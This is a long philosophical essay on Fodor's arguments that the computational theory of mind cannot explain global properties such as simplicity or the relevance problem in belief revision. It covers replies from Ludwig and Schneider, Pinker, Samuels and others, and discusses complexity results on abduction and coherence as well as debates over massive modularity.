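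A vending machine that takes more than one coin behaves like this too. Suppose a can costs sixty pence and you pay with three twenty-pence pieces. The first two coins produce nothing and the third produces a can. The machine tests only the size and weight of each coin, which are the same for all three, but the third has a different effect because the machine's internal state records the coins before it. Turing's machine also has internal states, so its response to a symbol can depend on what it read earlier.

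Fodor defined a belief's simplicity as whatever determines its effect on each theory you add it to. Ludwig and Schneider suggest that his step is appealing partly because "the simplicity of a belief" sounds like a measurement of the belief alone, like the weight of a brick, which adds the same amount to every pile. But his definition does not imply that a belief affects every theory equally. Similarly, if we defined the "size" of a quantity of mass as whatever about it determines how it changes the size of any object, we would not expect a gram to enlarge every object equally.

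Let C(T) be the complexity of a theory T, and let T + B be the same theory with the belief B added. Adding B then changes the complexity by C(T + B) − C(T), which is large for the sailing plan and zero for the driving plan. The rule that pairs each theory with this change is the same whether B currently belongs to a sailor's plan or a driver's, though it gives different numbers for different plans. Fodor's definition refers to whatever about B fixes this rule. His argument depends on the mistaken assumption that the same rule always gives the same number, which is true only of rules that ignore the theory.

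Ludwig and Schneider conclude that Fodor's argument is self-defeating. It requires that no unvarying feature of a belief have effects that vary from theory to theory. But Fodor's definition implies that a belief's simplicity is the same in every theory, and he observes, in cases like the trip to Chicago, that the effects of that simplicity differ between theories.

The paper itself raises the suspicion that this refutation exploits a careless definition, and later concedes that a definition cannot bring a property into existence. Perhaps nothing about a belief on its own determines how it will affect every theory, and the phrase "the simplicity of a belief" refers to nothing. If so, Fodor's argument does not defeat itself, but it does not succeed either. He would then have to show that no such property exists, and the sailing example does not show this, since the small program handles it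 using only the shapes of sentences.

### A second attempt

They then try to build a better argument for Fodor out of an idea he mentions just before his definition. As a toy model, he supposed that a representation's simplicity might be the number of basic symbols in it. NO WIND TOMORROW would score three, and would add three to the score of every plan. This cannot be the right measure, since it makes every new belief a complication, whereas the thought that one pipe has burst can simplify a person's account of two puddles. But it suggests how Fodor may have pictured the matter, with each belief having its own amount of the same quantity that the theory has. The revised argument makes that picture explicit:

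1. What a belief contributes to the complexity of a theory makes a difference to thinking.
2. A belief makes this contribution by being simple or complex to some degree, in the same sense in which the theory is.
3. When a part and a whole both have some degree of the same property, the part's degree adds to that of the whole.
4. So what a belief contributes to the complexity of a theory is additive (from 2 and 3).
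5. If CTM is true, what a belief contributes is the same in every context.
6. So if CTM is true, a belief always adds or takes away the same amount (from 4 and 5).
7. But the same belief makes a small difference to one theory and a large difference to another.
8. So CTM is false.

This version does not contradict itself, but Ludwig and Schneider reject two of its assumptions. They doubt that beliefs and plans are simple in the same sense. The complexity of a plan might be the number of independent steps it takes to reach the goal, but a belief about the wind has no steps and no goal. They also object to treating a theory as one long belief, made by joining all its beliefs with "and", because people hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. When a new observation conflicts with an old belief, someone who is sure of the old belief will complicate their theory to save it, while someone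 who half-believes it will drop it. One long belief with a single degree of confidence would not reproduce this behaviour.

Even if beliefs and theories were simple in the same sense, a belief's effect on a theory's simplicity could depend on more than the belief's own simplicity. Similarly, when a lump of matter is added to a star, the lump's mass may affect the star's size more than the lump's size does.

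Their main objection is to the claim that such properties always add up, and they refute it with squares. If a figure's complexity is its number of sides, a single square has a complexity of four. In one of their cases, adding a square to a six-sided figure leaves it with only four sides. This happens when three equal tiles form an L and a fourth fills the notch to make a large square. In their other case, adding a square increases the number of sides. For example, two tiles in a row make a rectangle with four sides, and placing a third against its long side to make an L gives six. If sides simply added up, the totals would have been ten and eight.

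The tile is the same in both cases, and "number of sides" means the same for the tile and the figure, but the result depends on the other tiles and on where the new one goes. Ludwig and Schneider compare the tile's position to whether a sentence goes in the belief box or the desire box. The example only has to refute a general claim about parts and wholes, so it works even though squares are not much like beliefs. Anyone who wants to revive the argument must explain what simplicity is and why it should add up when the number of sides does not. Fodor did not define simplicity for theories or plans.

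### Is computation local?

Ludwig and Schneider explain a belief's effect by its own unvarying features together with those of the other beliefs. This can sound like M(CTM), the version on which relations between representations matter. They reply that a property's effects can depend on its surroundings even if the property is not a relation to them. The gram's effect on the star depends on the rest of the star's mass, but the gram's mass is not a relation to the star. Similarly, the number of words in a sentence is not a relation to the rest of the text, although whether the text has an odd number of words depends on all its sentences.

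Modus ponens gives a further reason to accept their reply. A mechanism that follows the rule will infer MARY SWAM from JOHN RAN if its belief box also contains IF JOHN RAN THEN MARY SWAM, and will infer nothing if it doesn't. The effect of JOHN RAN thus depends on which other sentences are present. If E(CTM) ruled out every such dependence, it would rule out modus ponens, the standard example of classical computation, and no argument about simplicity would have been needed to refute it. If E(CTM) allows the dependence, it also allows NO WIND TOMORROW to have different effects alongside SAIL NEEDS WIND and alongside DRIVE NEEDS PETROL.

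The same point answers a simpler version of Fodor's argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the language of thought describes someone who thinks that it's raining. During a dry spell, their next thought may be that the garden needs it, and on a mountain hike it may be that it's time to turn back. The article presents this as a puzzle for CTM because the first thought has the same syntax both times. But a classical machine can reach different conclusions from the same premise when the other premises differ. Fodor's own example is harder to answer because it concerns how much a thought complicates a plan, which a fixed list of if-then rules does not obviously measure.

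Wilson questions whether computation is local even in the sense that Fodor took from Turing. Fodor's standard example of a computational property was a symbol's shape, but a given shape matters only to some systems. A word processor and a binary circuit respond to different shapes, depending on the code in use and how someone has set up the machine. A mechanism will infer B from A and "if A then B" only if the system as a whole includes modus ponens or a similar rule. Wilson therefore holds that the whole system computes, and that a symbol has computational properties only as part of it. He attributes the opposite view to "smallism", his term for a prejudice in favour of explaining things by their smallest parts.

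The philosophers John Searle and Steven Horst had also denied that bits of matter are symbols in their own right, and both took this as a reason to reject the computational theory. Wilson does not take it as one, since he holds that some things really do compute and that those things are systems.

Collins's vending machine illustrates the point, because the diameter of a fifty-pence piece releases a can only from a machine built to accept such coins. But Fodor could accept this and keep his argument. A system's rules stay the same whatever it currently believes, so the sailor and the driver can have minds with identical rules. Wilson has shown that a symbol's computational role depends on the rules, but Fodor needs it not to depend on the system's other beliefs. The objection is stronger against the view behind the argument. If a system's rules decide which shapes matter, they can also make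 it matter whether two sentences share a word, and a matching rule like the one in modus ponens already does this.

### Other global properties

Simplicity was Fodor's main example, but he also mentioned conservatism and the centrality of a belief to a theory. Ludwig and Schneider think neither would serve his argument better, though they say that only research could settle it. They argue that when the same item behaves differently in different surroundings, the explanation nearly always lies in unvarying features of the item and of the things around it. For example, Kepler's laws describe how planets move, and being a planet is a relational property because it requires orbiting a star. But physicists later explained those laws with more basic ones that do not mention planets. For Fodor to be right, a relational property like being a planet would have to appear in a law with no deeper explanation,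 and scientists have so far found no such law.

This makes it likely that some unvarying features of mental representations explain their effects on plans and theories. As Ludwig and Schneider acknowledge, it does not make it likely that those features are syntactic. The physical and chemical properties of nerve cells would fit the historical pattern equally well, and a brain could operate through them without manipulating sentences. Ludwig and Schneider's induction from physics therefore answers one objection to CTM but gives no reason to believe the theory.

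Fodor remarked in 1998 that nobody has reason to think simplicity is syntactic, and his point is still worth taking seriously. Formal rules such as modus ponens provably preserve truth, but no comparable result connects the shapes of sentences with what people find simple. The obvious measures, such as the number of symbols, give the wrong answers. The little program counted obstacles correctly only because someone had chosen suitable sentences for it. CTM's defenders therefore still need an account of simplicity, though Fodor did not show that they cannot give one.

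### Fodor's best answer

Fodor had a better reply than the claim that an unvarying feature must have an unvarying effect. Suppose his critics are right that a belief's effect on a theory depends on its own syntax and the syntax of everything else in the theory. Then any process that works out the effect has to take account of the rest of the theory. This is easy for a plan with two sentences. But if the theory is everything a person believes, the process must go through all of it for each new belief.

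Pinker finds this reply in Fodor's discussion of M(CTM). A computer of the M(CTM) kind could respond to global properties by processing a very large set of sentences at once, though Fodor warned that the set would have to be implausibly large, perhaps everything the system knows. In effect, the whole body of beliefs becomes one enormous sentence. The relations between individual beliefs are then part of that sentence's internal structure, so they count as its essential syntax and are compatible even with E(CTM). But nobody thinks people read through such a sentence whenever they change their minds.

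This worry is serious, but the word-count example also shows a limit to it. Whether a text has an odd or even number of words depends on every word in it. Yet a clerk who has kept track so far can update the answer without rereading anything, by remembering "odd" or "even" and switching after each new sentence with an odd number of words. A property can therefore depend on a whole text and still take very little work to keep up to date. Pinker makes a related complaint, that Fodor describes computers at the level programmers call "bare metal". The basic steps of a machine may be as local as Fodor says, but programs built from those steps can respond to much more than one symbol at a time.

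Nobody has found a way to keep track of simplicity that is as easy as the clerk's record. How much a new belief complicates a theory seems to depend on what the other beliefs are about, and a single running total would lose that information. A process for judging simplicity would have less to do if, as the evidence on belief change suggests, it considered only a limited group of beliefs, but it would first have to identify those beliefs.

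Schneider returned to the subject on her own in *Yes, It Does* (2008), where she called the problem of global properties a "non-problem" and the problem of relevance a serious research issue. She is right that Fodor's argument does not prove that global properties are beyond a classical machine. Such a machine can respond to something that varies with context, as it does when it adds NO WIND TOMORROW to two different plans. But this does not settle whether it could do the same with a lifetime's beliefs in the time a person takes. In a footnote, Pinker says he cannot tell whether Fodor meant that no Turing machine could do what people do, or only that none could do it with human speed and efficiency. Fodor's argument does not establish the first, stronger claim. The second is about speed and efficiency, which depend on how many beliefs a thinker must consult before changing one.

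## Finding what is relevant without searching everything

A person who finds water on the kitchen floor may remember within seconds that the woman upstairs is waiting for a plumber. Suppose a program stored the same beliefs as a list of sentences and could test whether a sentence bears on a puddle. It could find the one about the plumber by testing every sentence, but if the list was long enough, this would take far longer than the person took. The relevance problem is how a thinker finds the beliefs that bear on a question without examining all of them, and it was Fodor's other reason for doubting that the computational theory covers ordinary thinking.

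Ludwig and Schneider distinguish this problem from the globality argument. If that argument were sound, a process that responds only to syntax could not track simplicity however long it ran. The relevance problem is that a computer might eventually get the right answer but would take too long to be a believable model of a human being. Ludwig and Schneider therefore treat relevance as an empirical puzzle, and past failures to solve it as some evidence, but not proof, that later attempts will fail. Fodor was less patient. His advice, which Pinker quotes with some irritation, was "Do nothing about abduction" until somebody has a good idea.

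### The frame problem and how its meaning changed

Fodor called his difficulty the frame problem, a name he took from artificial intelligence, where it had a narrower meaning. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a program to work out the effects of actions by logical proof. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number in the telephone book and then makes a call. To prove that the call would go through, they had to add a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because this does not follow from logic alone.

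Every action needs a statement for each fact that it leaves unchanged. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact, that could mean almost 100,000 statements. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson avoided this in STRIPS, a planning program of 1971. They gave each action a list of the facts it makes true and a list of the facts it makes false, and the program left everything else as it was. Logicians took longer to do the same within a formal logic, but they had several methods by the late 1990s.

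Fodor used the name "frame problem" for the much wider question of how a thinker knows what to reconsider when something changes. In a 1987 essay he called it Hamlet's problem, the problem of when to stop thinking. He also argued that "leave everything else as it was" is not a general solution, and invented the fridgeon to show why. A particle is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's refrigerator is switched on. Switching on the refrigerator therefore changes a fact about every particle in the universe, so a program that tracked fridgeons would go wrong if it assumed that most facts stay the same. The rule works only if someone has already chosen sensible properties to track, and Fodor thought nobody could say in general which properties those are. Hayes replied in the same volume that Fodor had misunderstood the frame problem.

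Hayes was right about the original meaning, but the wider question is still real, and solving the narrow problem does not answer it. STRIPS works because a programmer lists the effects of each action beforehand, and nobody had listed how a plumber's absence would affect the floor below.

### What a search costs

How long a search takes depends on what the thinker has to do with the beliefs. Suppose a person has a million beliefs and a machine performs a million steps per second.

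| Task | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Examine each of a million beliefs once | 1 million | 1 second |
| Compare every pair among a million beliefs | about 500 billion | about 5.8 days |
| Try every true-or-false assignment to 50 propositions | about 1,126 trillion | about 36 years |
| Try every true-or-false assignment to 60 propositions | about 1.15 million trillion | about 36,500 years |

The third and fourth tasks are the obvious way to find out whether a set of beliefs is consistent. A set is consistent if all its members can be true together, so one can go through the possible combinations of true and false and look for one that makes them all true. Comparing beliefs two at a time is not enough. Any two of David Lewis's three beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway could be true together, but all three could not.

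Each new proposition doubles the number of combinations, so 51 propositions would take about 71 years. Faster machines therefore help little. A machine a thousand times as fast would check 50 propositions in 13 days, but in 36 years it could check only about 60. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even that computer would need longer than the age of the universe to check 138 independent propositions.

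Reading through a million beliefs is a much smaller obstacle. The estimate of one second is already close to the speed of human thought, and it assumes that the machine does one thing at a time. Samuels points out in *Classical Computational Models* that a classical theory need not assume this. If a million simple units each held one belief and all tested them at once, a complete pass would take one step.

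Checking a person's beliefs for consistency by testing every combination of truth values would take too long even if the brain did it in parallel. A person has far more than 80 beliefs. If each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons could test one combination every millisecond, which is a very generous assumption, checking 50 propositions would take 13 seconds, but checking 80 would take more than 400 years.

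The objection is weak if it concerns only the number of beliefs, but very strong if people must keep all their beliefs consistent by checking the combinations. Nobody has shown that people do this, and Lewis's own case suggests that they don't.

### What complexity theory proves

There might be a better method than the exhaustive one. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the work needed to solve a problem must grow with the problem's size, whichever method is used. A method counts as fast if its work grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size. Comparing every pair of beliefs is fast in this sense, since doubling the number of beliefs roughly quadruples the work, but trying every combination is not.

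Many problems have answers that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check the 44,850 pairs in a list of 300 names, but nobody knows a much better way to find such a group than trying every group of 300. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved, in effect, that testing a set of statements for consistency is NP-hard.

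Tom Bylander, Dean Allemang, Michael Tanner and John Josephson studied inference to the best explanation in *The Computational Complexity of Abduction* (1991). They defined a problem by a set of observations, a set of hypotheses, and the observations that each combination of hypotheses would explain. An explanation had to account for every observation and contain no unnecessary hypotheses.

In the simplest version, each hypothesis explains the same things whatever else is true. Suppose there is a puddle on the floor, a damp patch on the ceiling and a dripping noise. A leak upstairs would explain the puddle and the patch, rain through the window would explain the puddle, and a worn tap would explain the noise. One can start by assuming all three and then try removing each in turn. The rain can go, because the other two still explain everything without it. The leak and the tap stay, because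 nothing else explains the patch or the noise. This takes one check per hypothesis, so 50 hypotheses take 50 checks, although there are over a thousand trillion combinations.

The method no longer works when some hypotheses exclude others, because one can't begin by assuming them all. Bylander and his colleagues proved that even finding out whether any explanation exists is then NP-hard. The same is true when one hypothesis can cancel the effect of another, as an open drain would carry away the water from a leak. Finding the most plausible explanation is also NP-hard in general, even when the hypotheses do not interfere with one another. Everyday explanation seems to involve hypotheses that exclude each other, hypotheses that cancel each other's effects, and a search for the most plausible explanation.

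A result about coherence comes closer to Fodor's Quinean picture. In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1998), Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt treated a body of beliefs as a set of propositions to accept or reject. Some pairs fit together, so one should accept both or reject both. Other pairs conflict, so one should accept one and reject the other. Each pair has a weight, and the most coherent view respects pairs with the greatest total weight. They proved that finding this view is NP-hard.

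These proofs do not rule out fast methods for these problems, though none is known and most specialists expect that none exists. Whether they exist depends on P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. That question was still open at the start of December 2026. Fortnow is convinced that the answer is no, and that he will not live to see a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence in the same answer at 96 per cent.

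One related belief, the exponential time hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026. It held that the work needed to test consistency in the worst case must multiply by at least some fixed factor for each proposition added. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic followed with another. The new method makes no practical difference to a thinker with 50 propositions. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculates that the OpenAI algorithm gains nothing over exhaustive search on any problem with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. The results of Bylander and of Thagard did not depend on the hypothesis, so they still stand.

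NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, and other cases can be much easier. Suppose 50 propositions form a chain in which each implies the next. If a program guesses that the first is true, the other 49 follow, and it has a consistent assignment after 50 steps instead of 36 years. Engineers test consistency with programs that exploit such structure. These programs make a guess, follow its consequences, and when they reach a contradiction, record the combination that caused it so they never try it again. They routinely handle industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of propositions. As Computational Complexity points out, such solvers could work well on the problems people care about even if P and NP are different.

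In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), Iris van Rooij argued that a theory misdescribes people if it credits them with solving a problem that no finite system could solve in the available time. But she thought it too strict to reject every theory that involves an NP-hard problem, because the difficulty often comes from one feature of the problem that may be small in real life. For example, when someone is working out which set of propositions is most coherent, ten conflicting pairs involve at most 20 propositions, which can be accepted or rejected in about a million ways. For each of these ways, a standard fast method finds which of the remaining propositions to accept or reject, however many there are. A person with a huge number of beliefs but few conflicts among them could therefore, in principle, work out which view is the most coherent.

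None of this counts against CTM in particular, because giving up CTM would not make the problem easier. Suppose the brain finds the best explanation quickly by some process that is not classical computation. If an ordinary computer could simulate that process without an enormous loss of speed, it could also find the best explanation quickly, which most specialists think is impossible in general. The proofs are evidence that people do not always find the best explanation, that the explanations they look for have a structure that makes them easier to find, or both.

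### Choosing a short cut

The usual response is that people use heuristics instead of searching everything. Fodor considered this in the 2000 book, writing that perhaps people only appear to succeed at abduction and actually rely on local approximations that they pick case by case. He replied that picking the right approximation often requires abduction itself, and he used the potato investor to show why.

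Whether to buy potato futures depends on the state of the market and much else, so you might ask an easier question, what Jones advises, and do that. But whether it is wise to follow Jones depends on your other beliefs. If he is Dow Jones, for instance, it matters that the question is financial. You could adopt a further rule, such as trusting advisers who have been right before, but whether a good record with wheat is a reason to trust someone about potatoes also depends on your other beliefs. Fodor saw no sign that the questions become less global as you add rules.

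Pinker answers this regress with the same point, that real investors rely on a few cues and often go wrong. If people choose their advisers badly, a theory of their choices need not include a good method of choosing advisers.

Fodor's own philosophy supplies a more direct answer. In his reply to Dennett about the chess program, Fodor granted that a system may follow a rule because of the way it works. A person can likewise follow a heuristic without having selected it. If people are so built, or so trained, that a confident voice makes them more inclined to agree, then they made no earlier decision about confident voices, and the series stops at the first step. Hamlet's problem could have a similar solution. A thinker might stop when time runs out, or when a few attempts have turned up nothing new. A thinker who follows such a rule will sometimes stop too early, as people do.

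A heuristic can work well even if nobody chooses it. Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer asked students in Chicago and Germany whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About 62 per cent of the Chicago students correctly said San Diego, while all the German students did, though they knew less about both cities. Many of the German students had never heard of San Antonio, and picking the name one recognises gives the right answer here because people tend to hear more about large cities. The American students could not use this rule because they recognised both names.

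The rule would be a poor guide to which of two cities is further north, so something must still determine when a person uses it. In *SSL: A Theory of How People Learn to Select Strategies* (2006), Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto tested whether people learn from feedback which strategy to use. Participants repeatedly judged which of two companies was more creditworthy and were told each time whether they were right. Relying on the single best cue worked well for some participants, while weighing all the cues together worked well for others. People gradually moved towards the strategy that was succeeding. They could have done this without reasoning about the strategies' merits, if success made them more likely to use the same strategy again.

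This kind of learning stops Fodor's regress wherever similar questions come up repeatedly and the results are clear. It helps less with the wet kitchen floor, which may come up once in ten years. Short cuts are also not guaranteed to get near the best answer. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij argued in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that for some standard models of reasoning under uncertainty, coming close to the right answer is in general as hard as finding it. Anyone who explains human success by heuristics therefore has to say what in people's surroundings makes their heuristics succeed.

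### Indexing in advance

Pinker uses search engines to show how narrow Fodor's picture of computers was. A search engine goes through web pages beforehand and builds a database of which words occur on which pages and which pages link to which. When a query arrives, the engine consults this database instead of reading the web. It can therefore respond in a fraction of a second, even to a property as global as which page on the whole web is likely to matter most.

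The same method would work for beliefs. Suppose each of a million beliefs contains eight concepts, drawn evenly from a stock of 8,000. Each concept then occurs in 1,000 beliefs on average. An index listing the beliefs that contain each concept has eight million entries, which take eight seconds to write at one microsecond each, and a new belief adds eight more. To answer a question about WATER, KITCHEN and FLOOR, the machine goes through three lists of about 1,000 beliefs each, which takes three milliseconds. A classical model can do this because, unlike Turing's machine, it can go directly to a stored item.

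But the neighbour's complaint did not mention water, kitchens or floors, so it is on none of the three lists. The program could look up all the other concepts in the 3,000 beliefs on those lists. Those beliefs contain about 24,000 occurrences of concepts, enough to include nearly all of the 8,000 concepts, so the second round would call up almost everything the thinker believes, and the index would save almost no searching.

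Combining cues works much better. On these figures, two unrelated concepts occur together in only about one belief out of the million, so a thinker who asks what is upstairs and has to do with plumbing will recall the neighbour's complaint and almost nothing else. Getting from the puddle to those two concepts takes a little general knowledge. Water in a house comes from rain, pipes, appliances or the flat above, and someone who checks each of these against memory will soon reach the plumber. A classical machine could carry out every step without looking at everything, provided it already had the list of usual sources of water.

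Some connections do not follow any such list. Ludwig and Schneider mention a person who is reminded of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony by the thought of cold, because they first heard it on a cold day. A subject index would not link the two, though a record of which experiences occurred together would. Similarly, no standard list of places to look for the origin of species would have led Darwin to Malthus.

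Pinker says that human memory, unlike a search engine, does not rely on a huge index compiled in advance. He favors a model in which one set of ideas directly activates others that share some of its content, as in a constraint network. The search engine therefore shows only that computers can answer a question without reading everything they store.

Psychologists have found evidence that memory does some of its sorting beforehand. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), John Anderson and Lael Schooler examined the words in *New York Times* headlines, in speech to young children and in email one of them had received. A word that had appeared recently or often was more likely to appear again, and this likelihood fell over time in much the same way as people's recall does. Memory seems to keep most accessible what a person is most likely to need. That would help more with a remark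 from last week than with one from ten years ago. Because this sorting depends on what has usually been useful, it cannot by itself pick out what is useful for an unusual question.

### Several problems under one name

Richard Samuels argued in *Classical Computationalism and the Many Problems of Cognitive Relevance* (2010) that critics who speak of "the" relevance problem have several problems in mind, and that none of them is a good reason to reject the classical theory.

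Some of these objections rest on an overestimate of what people can do. If people always found every relevant belief or reached the best explanation, the complexity results would make their success very hard to account for. But most of the students who had read about the general and the fortress did not think of that story when they tried to treat the tumour.

Other objections target claims that the classical theory doesn't require, for example that the mind must go through its memory in sequence, as Turing's machine goes along its tape. Fodor invited this reading by writing of "Turing architecture", but classical models have had direct access to memory for decades. Direct access gives up local search but can keep the locality Fodor thought essential to computation, because each operation can still depend only on the form of the symbols it is applied to.

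According to Samuels, the hard research questions that remain are ones that any adequate theory of thinking has to answer, classical or not. Schneider similarly denies, in *Yes, it does*, that the relevance problem justifies Fodor's pessimism about cognitive science and CTM. They are right that the problem is not peculiar to CTM. A theory that replaces mental sentences with networks of neuron-like units, or with some process nobody has thought of yet, must also explain why the plumber came to mind and the date of the Battle of Hastings did not. Fodor could fairly reply that CTM still has the problem, but a problem that every theory shares is not a reason to prefer another theory.

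A narrower version of Fodor's problem still has force. People don't consult all their beliefs, and they often fail to find the best explanation, but a theory of cognition must still explain why a belief from a distant subject comes to mind as often as it does, when nobody had marked it as relevant beforehand and no familiar list of possibilities leads to it. Calculating how much computation a search takes cannot settle this, because the amount depends on which cues the thinker uses, and no one has a good general account of where the cues for unfamiliar questions come from. An adequate theory would predict, for instance, which students would think of the general's divided army without a hint.

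## Whether a mind made of modules avoids the problem

Massive modularity is the view that the mind, including the systems Fodor called central, consists wholly or mostly of specialised systems. If each system could consult only a few hundred stored items instead of a million, people could form beliefs and make plans without any exhaustive search, and the relevance problem might disappear. The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed massive modularity under that name in 1994. In *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (2001), he calls his thesis "extremist" and recalls that John Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, gently warned him against going too far.

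Carruthers, in *Modularity, language, and the flexibility of thought*, derives massive modularity from Fodor's own premises. The mind is a computational system, and a process that draws on everything a person believes would need an unmanageable amount of computation, so the mind must consist wholly or largely of modules. Fodor instead held that thinking does draw on everything a person believes, so it cannot all be computation. He agreed that massive modularity, if true, would solve his difficulties with the computational theory, or at least postpone them, but he thought it was clearly false.

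The premise about unmanageable computation is weaker than either of them supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Samuels's point that a system can have access to a whole memory but look at very little of it, for example by using an index of beliefs. A small store does not guarantee a short computation either. A module that checked as few as 60 propositions for consistency by trying every combination of truth values would take far longer than a lifetime. So the need to keep computation short does not show that the mind is made of modules, though it may be.

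### Bringing two stores together

Fodor objected that a wholly modular mind could not do the thinking that people seem to do. Suppose one module stores beliefs about physical things, such as puddles and pipes, and another stores beliefs about people. The first stores the fact that the kitchen floor is wet, and the second stores the neighbour's complaint about her plumber. Neither module can use the other's beliefs, so neither can infer that the neighbour's pipe is leaking, even though together they hold all the information needed.

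Sperber replies that it is naive to expect one part of the mind to do the thinking. An optimist can say that the whole network of modules thinks and has access to everything. This is fair, but something in the network still has to connect the puddle with the complaint.

Carruthers proposes that the language system receives the results of many other modules and can join them in one sentence, such as "There is water under the flat of the woman whose plumber didn't come". A person can then say this sentence silently, and the other modules can respond to it as they would to speech. When we interpret other people's remarks and decide whether to believe them, we prefer readings that are simple, relevant and consistent with what we know. He suggests that the same preferences, applied to our own inner speech, amount to a "virtual" faculty of abduction, or inference to the best explanation.

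The main experimental support for the idea that language joins information from separate modules comes from studies of how people find their bearings. Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke disoriented young children in a rectangular room and had them look for a hidden object. The children used the shape of the room and ignored the colour of its walls, as rats had done in earlier experiments. Adults used both, looking, for example, to the left of the blue wall. But Valeria Sovrano and her colleagues later found that fish can also combine a room's shape with the colour of a wall, so language is not necessary for joining these two kinds of information.

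Carruthers's account of abduction also relies on our ability to interpret speech, which is just as hard to explain. Working out what a speaker means can depend on almost anything the listener knows. If a friend looks at your kitchen floor and says "Some people never call a plumber", you have to know about the woman upstairs and her leak to understand the remark. The account therefore has to explain how listeners find the right facts.

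### What must happen before a module can start

Fodor's other objection, which he called the input problem, concerns how information reaches the right module. His main example was a cheat-detection module proposed by Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides. Their evidence comes from a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, and most people miss the 7. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and each card shows a person's drink or age, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the difference to a module that detects people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

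A cheat detector works only on social exchanges, in which someone owes something for a benefit, so something must first classify the situation as an exchange. Suppose your neighbour walks off with your ladder. He may be stealing it, or he may have promised last week to mend your gate in return for borrowing it, in which case you should check whether he has mended the gate. Fodor asked what does the classifying. If a general system goes through all incoming information and labels some of it EXCHANGE, that system is less specialised than the cheat detector, and the mind does not consist only of equally specialised systems. If a specialised module spots exchanges, it too responds only to certain inputs, so something must pick out those inputs, and the same choice between a general system and a specialised one arises again.

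The series could end at the senses if every exchange looked or sounded different from everything else. Fodor thought this wildly implausible, because people recognise exchanges from subtle cues. For example, someone who sees a man with a ladder cannot tell from that alone that he has promised to mend a gate.

Pinker replies that psychologists have known since 1944 how the mind might begin to recognise an exchange. In that year Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving, and nearly all the viewers described the shapes as characters who chased, fought or helped one another. Movement alone can thus suggest helping and harming, which are ingredients of exchange. Pinker adds that a system that infers people's goals from their behaviour might provide input to the one that recognises exchanges, and that some of the systems providing input might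 handle every subject. The film shows that, in some cases, this chain of systems can be traced back to the senses and end there. The ladder is a harder case, because whether it involves an exchange depends on a remembered promise.

Pinker's general suppliers are a version of the general system that Fodor thought would refute massive modularity, but they are less of a problem than he supposed. Sperber distinguishes a module's inputs from its database, the stored information it may consult. A word-recognition system takes in the sounds of speech and consults a mental dictionary. A system could likewise check every incoming sentence for the word PROMISED and label those that contain it, with only that word in its database. It would accept sentences on any subject and never have to search a memory. The input problem therefore counts against the claim that all mental systems are equally specialised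 by subject, but it does not show that any of them has to be unencapsulated, and encapsulation is what limits how much a system can search.

Fodor also doubted that an encapsulated system could recognise exchanges reliably. A check for PROMISED would miss a promise made with a nod. This is his worry about abduction applied to a single question. Wilson notes that the input problem does not depend on empirical details. But experiments could measure how well people recognise exchanges and which cues they use. If people often fail when the usual cues are missing, an encapsulated system might do just as well.

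Clarke doubts that people reach the classification by reasoning at all. He imagines a customer, Veronica, who meets a dishonest salesman in a used-car lot. He finds it implausible that she works out that this is an exchange in which someone may cheat, and then decides to reason by the appropriate rule of logic. Fodor told him in a 2002 email that abduction need not be explicit. That reply is enough for this example, since Veronica could draw on many of her beliefs without noticing.

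### Mental organs and evolved short cuts

Unlike Fodor's modules, Pinker's "organs of computation" are not sealed off from information that might be useful, although they process some kinds of information before others. He compares them to the blood and the skin, which are specialised but interact with nearly everything else in the body. He suggests about two dozen emotions and ways of reasoning, which he thinks is hardly a massive number.

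On his account, specialisation helps with relevance because each organ comes with assumptions about what matters. People predict how a rock will bounce from its size and shape, without considering opinions and wants as they would when predicting what a person will do.

This rules out a huge number of useless questions. But the explanation for the wet floor was in something a person had said, and an organ for physical objects would not consider that early on. Organs that can use such information still need a way to find it, and Fodor's first objection applies to organs that can't. Pinker's mental organs avoid the objections to encapsulated modules because they are not encapsulated, but encapsulation was meant to limit the search.

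Clarke tries to find a place for abduction in a modular mind. He suggests that natural selection has already done much of what abduction requires, by building modules whose results are simple and coherent even though no module assesses simplicity or coherence. His best example comes from the psychologist Charles Gallistel. A desert ant in Tunisia wanders in loops until it finds food, then turns to within one or two degrees of the direction of its nest, a hole one millimetre wide and 40 metres away. It runs 43 metres in a straight line and begins to search. The ant has kept track of its position from its speed, direction and time spent moving.

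The ant's very simple route does not show that it can judge simplicity. When researchers move a homing ant, it runs the distance and direction that would have taken it home from the original spot. Its module solves one recurring problem and goes wrong when an unusual fact matters. Human abductive reasoning is puzzling because people sometimes do use the unusual fact, even in cases natural selection cannot have prepared them for, such as that of the neighbour and her plumber.

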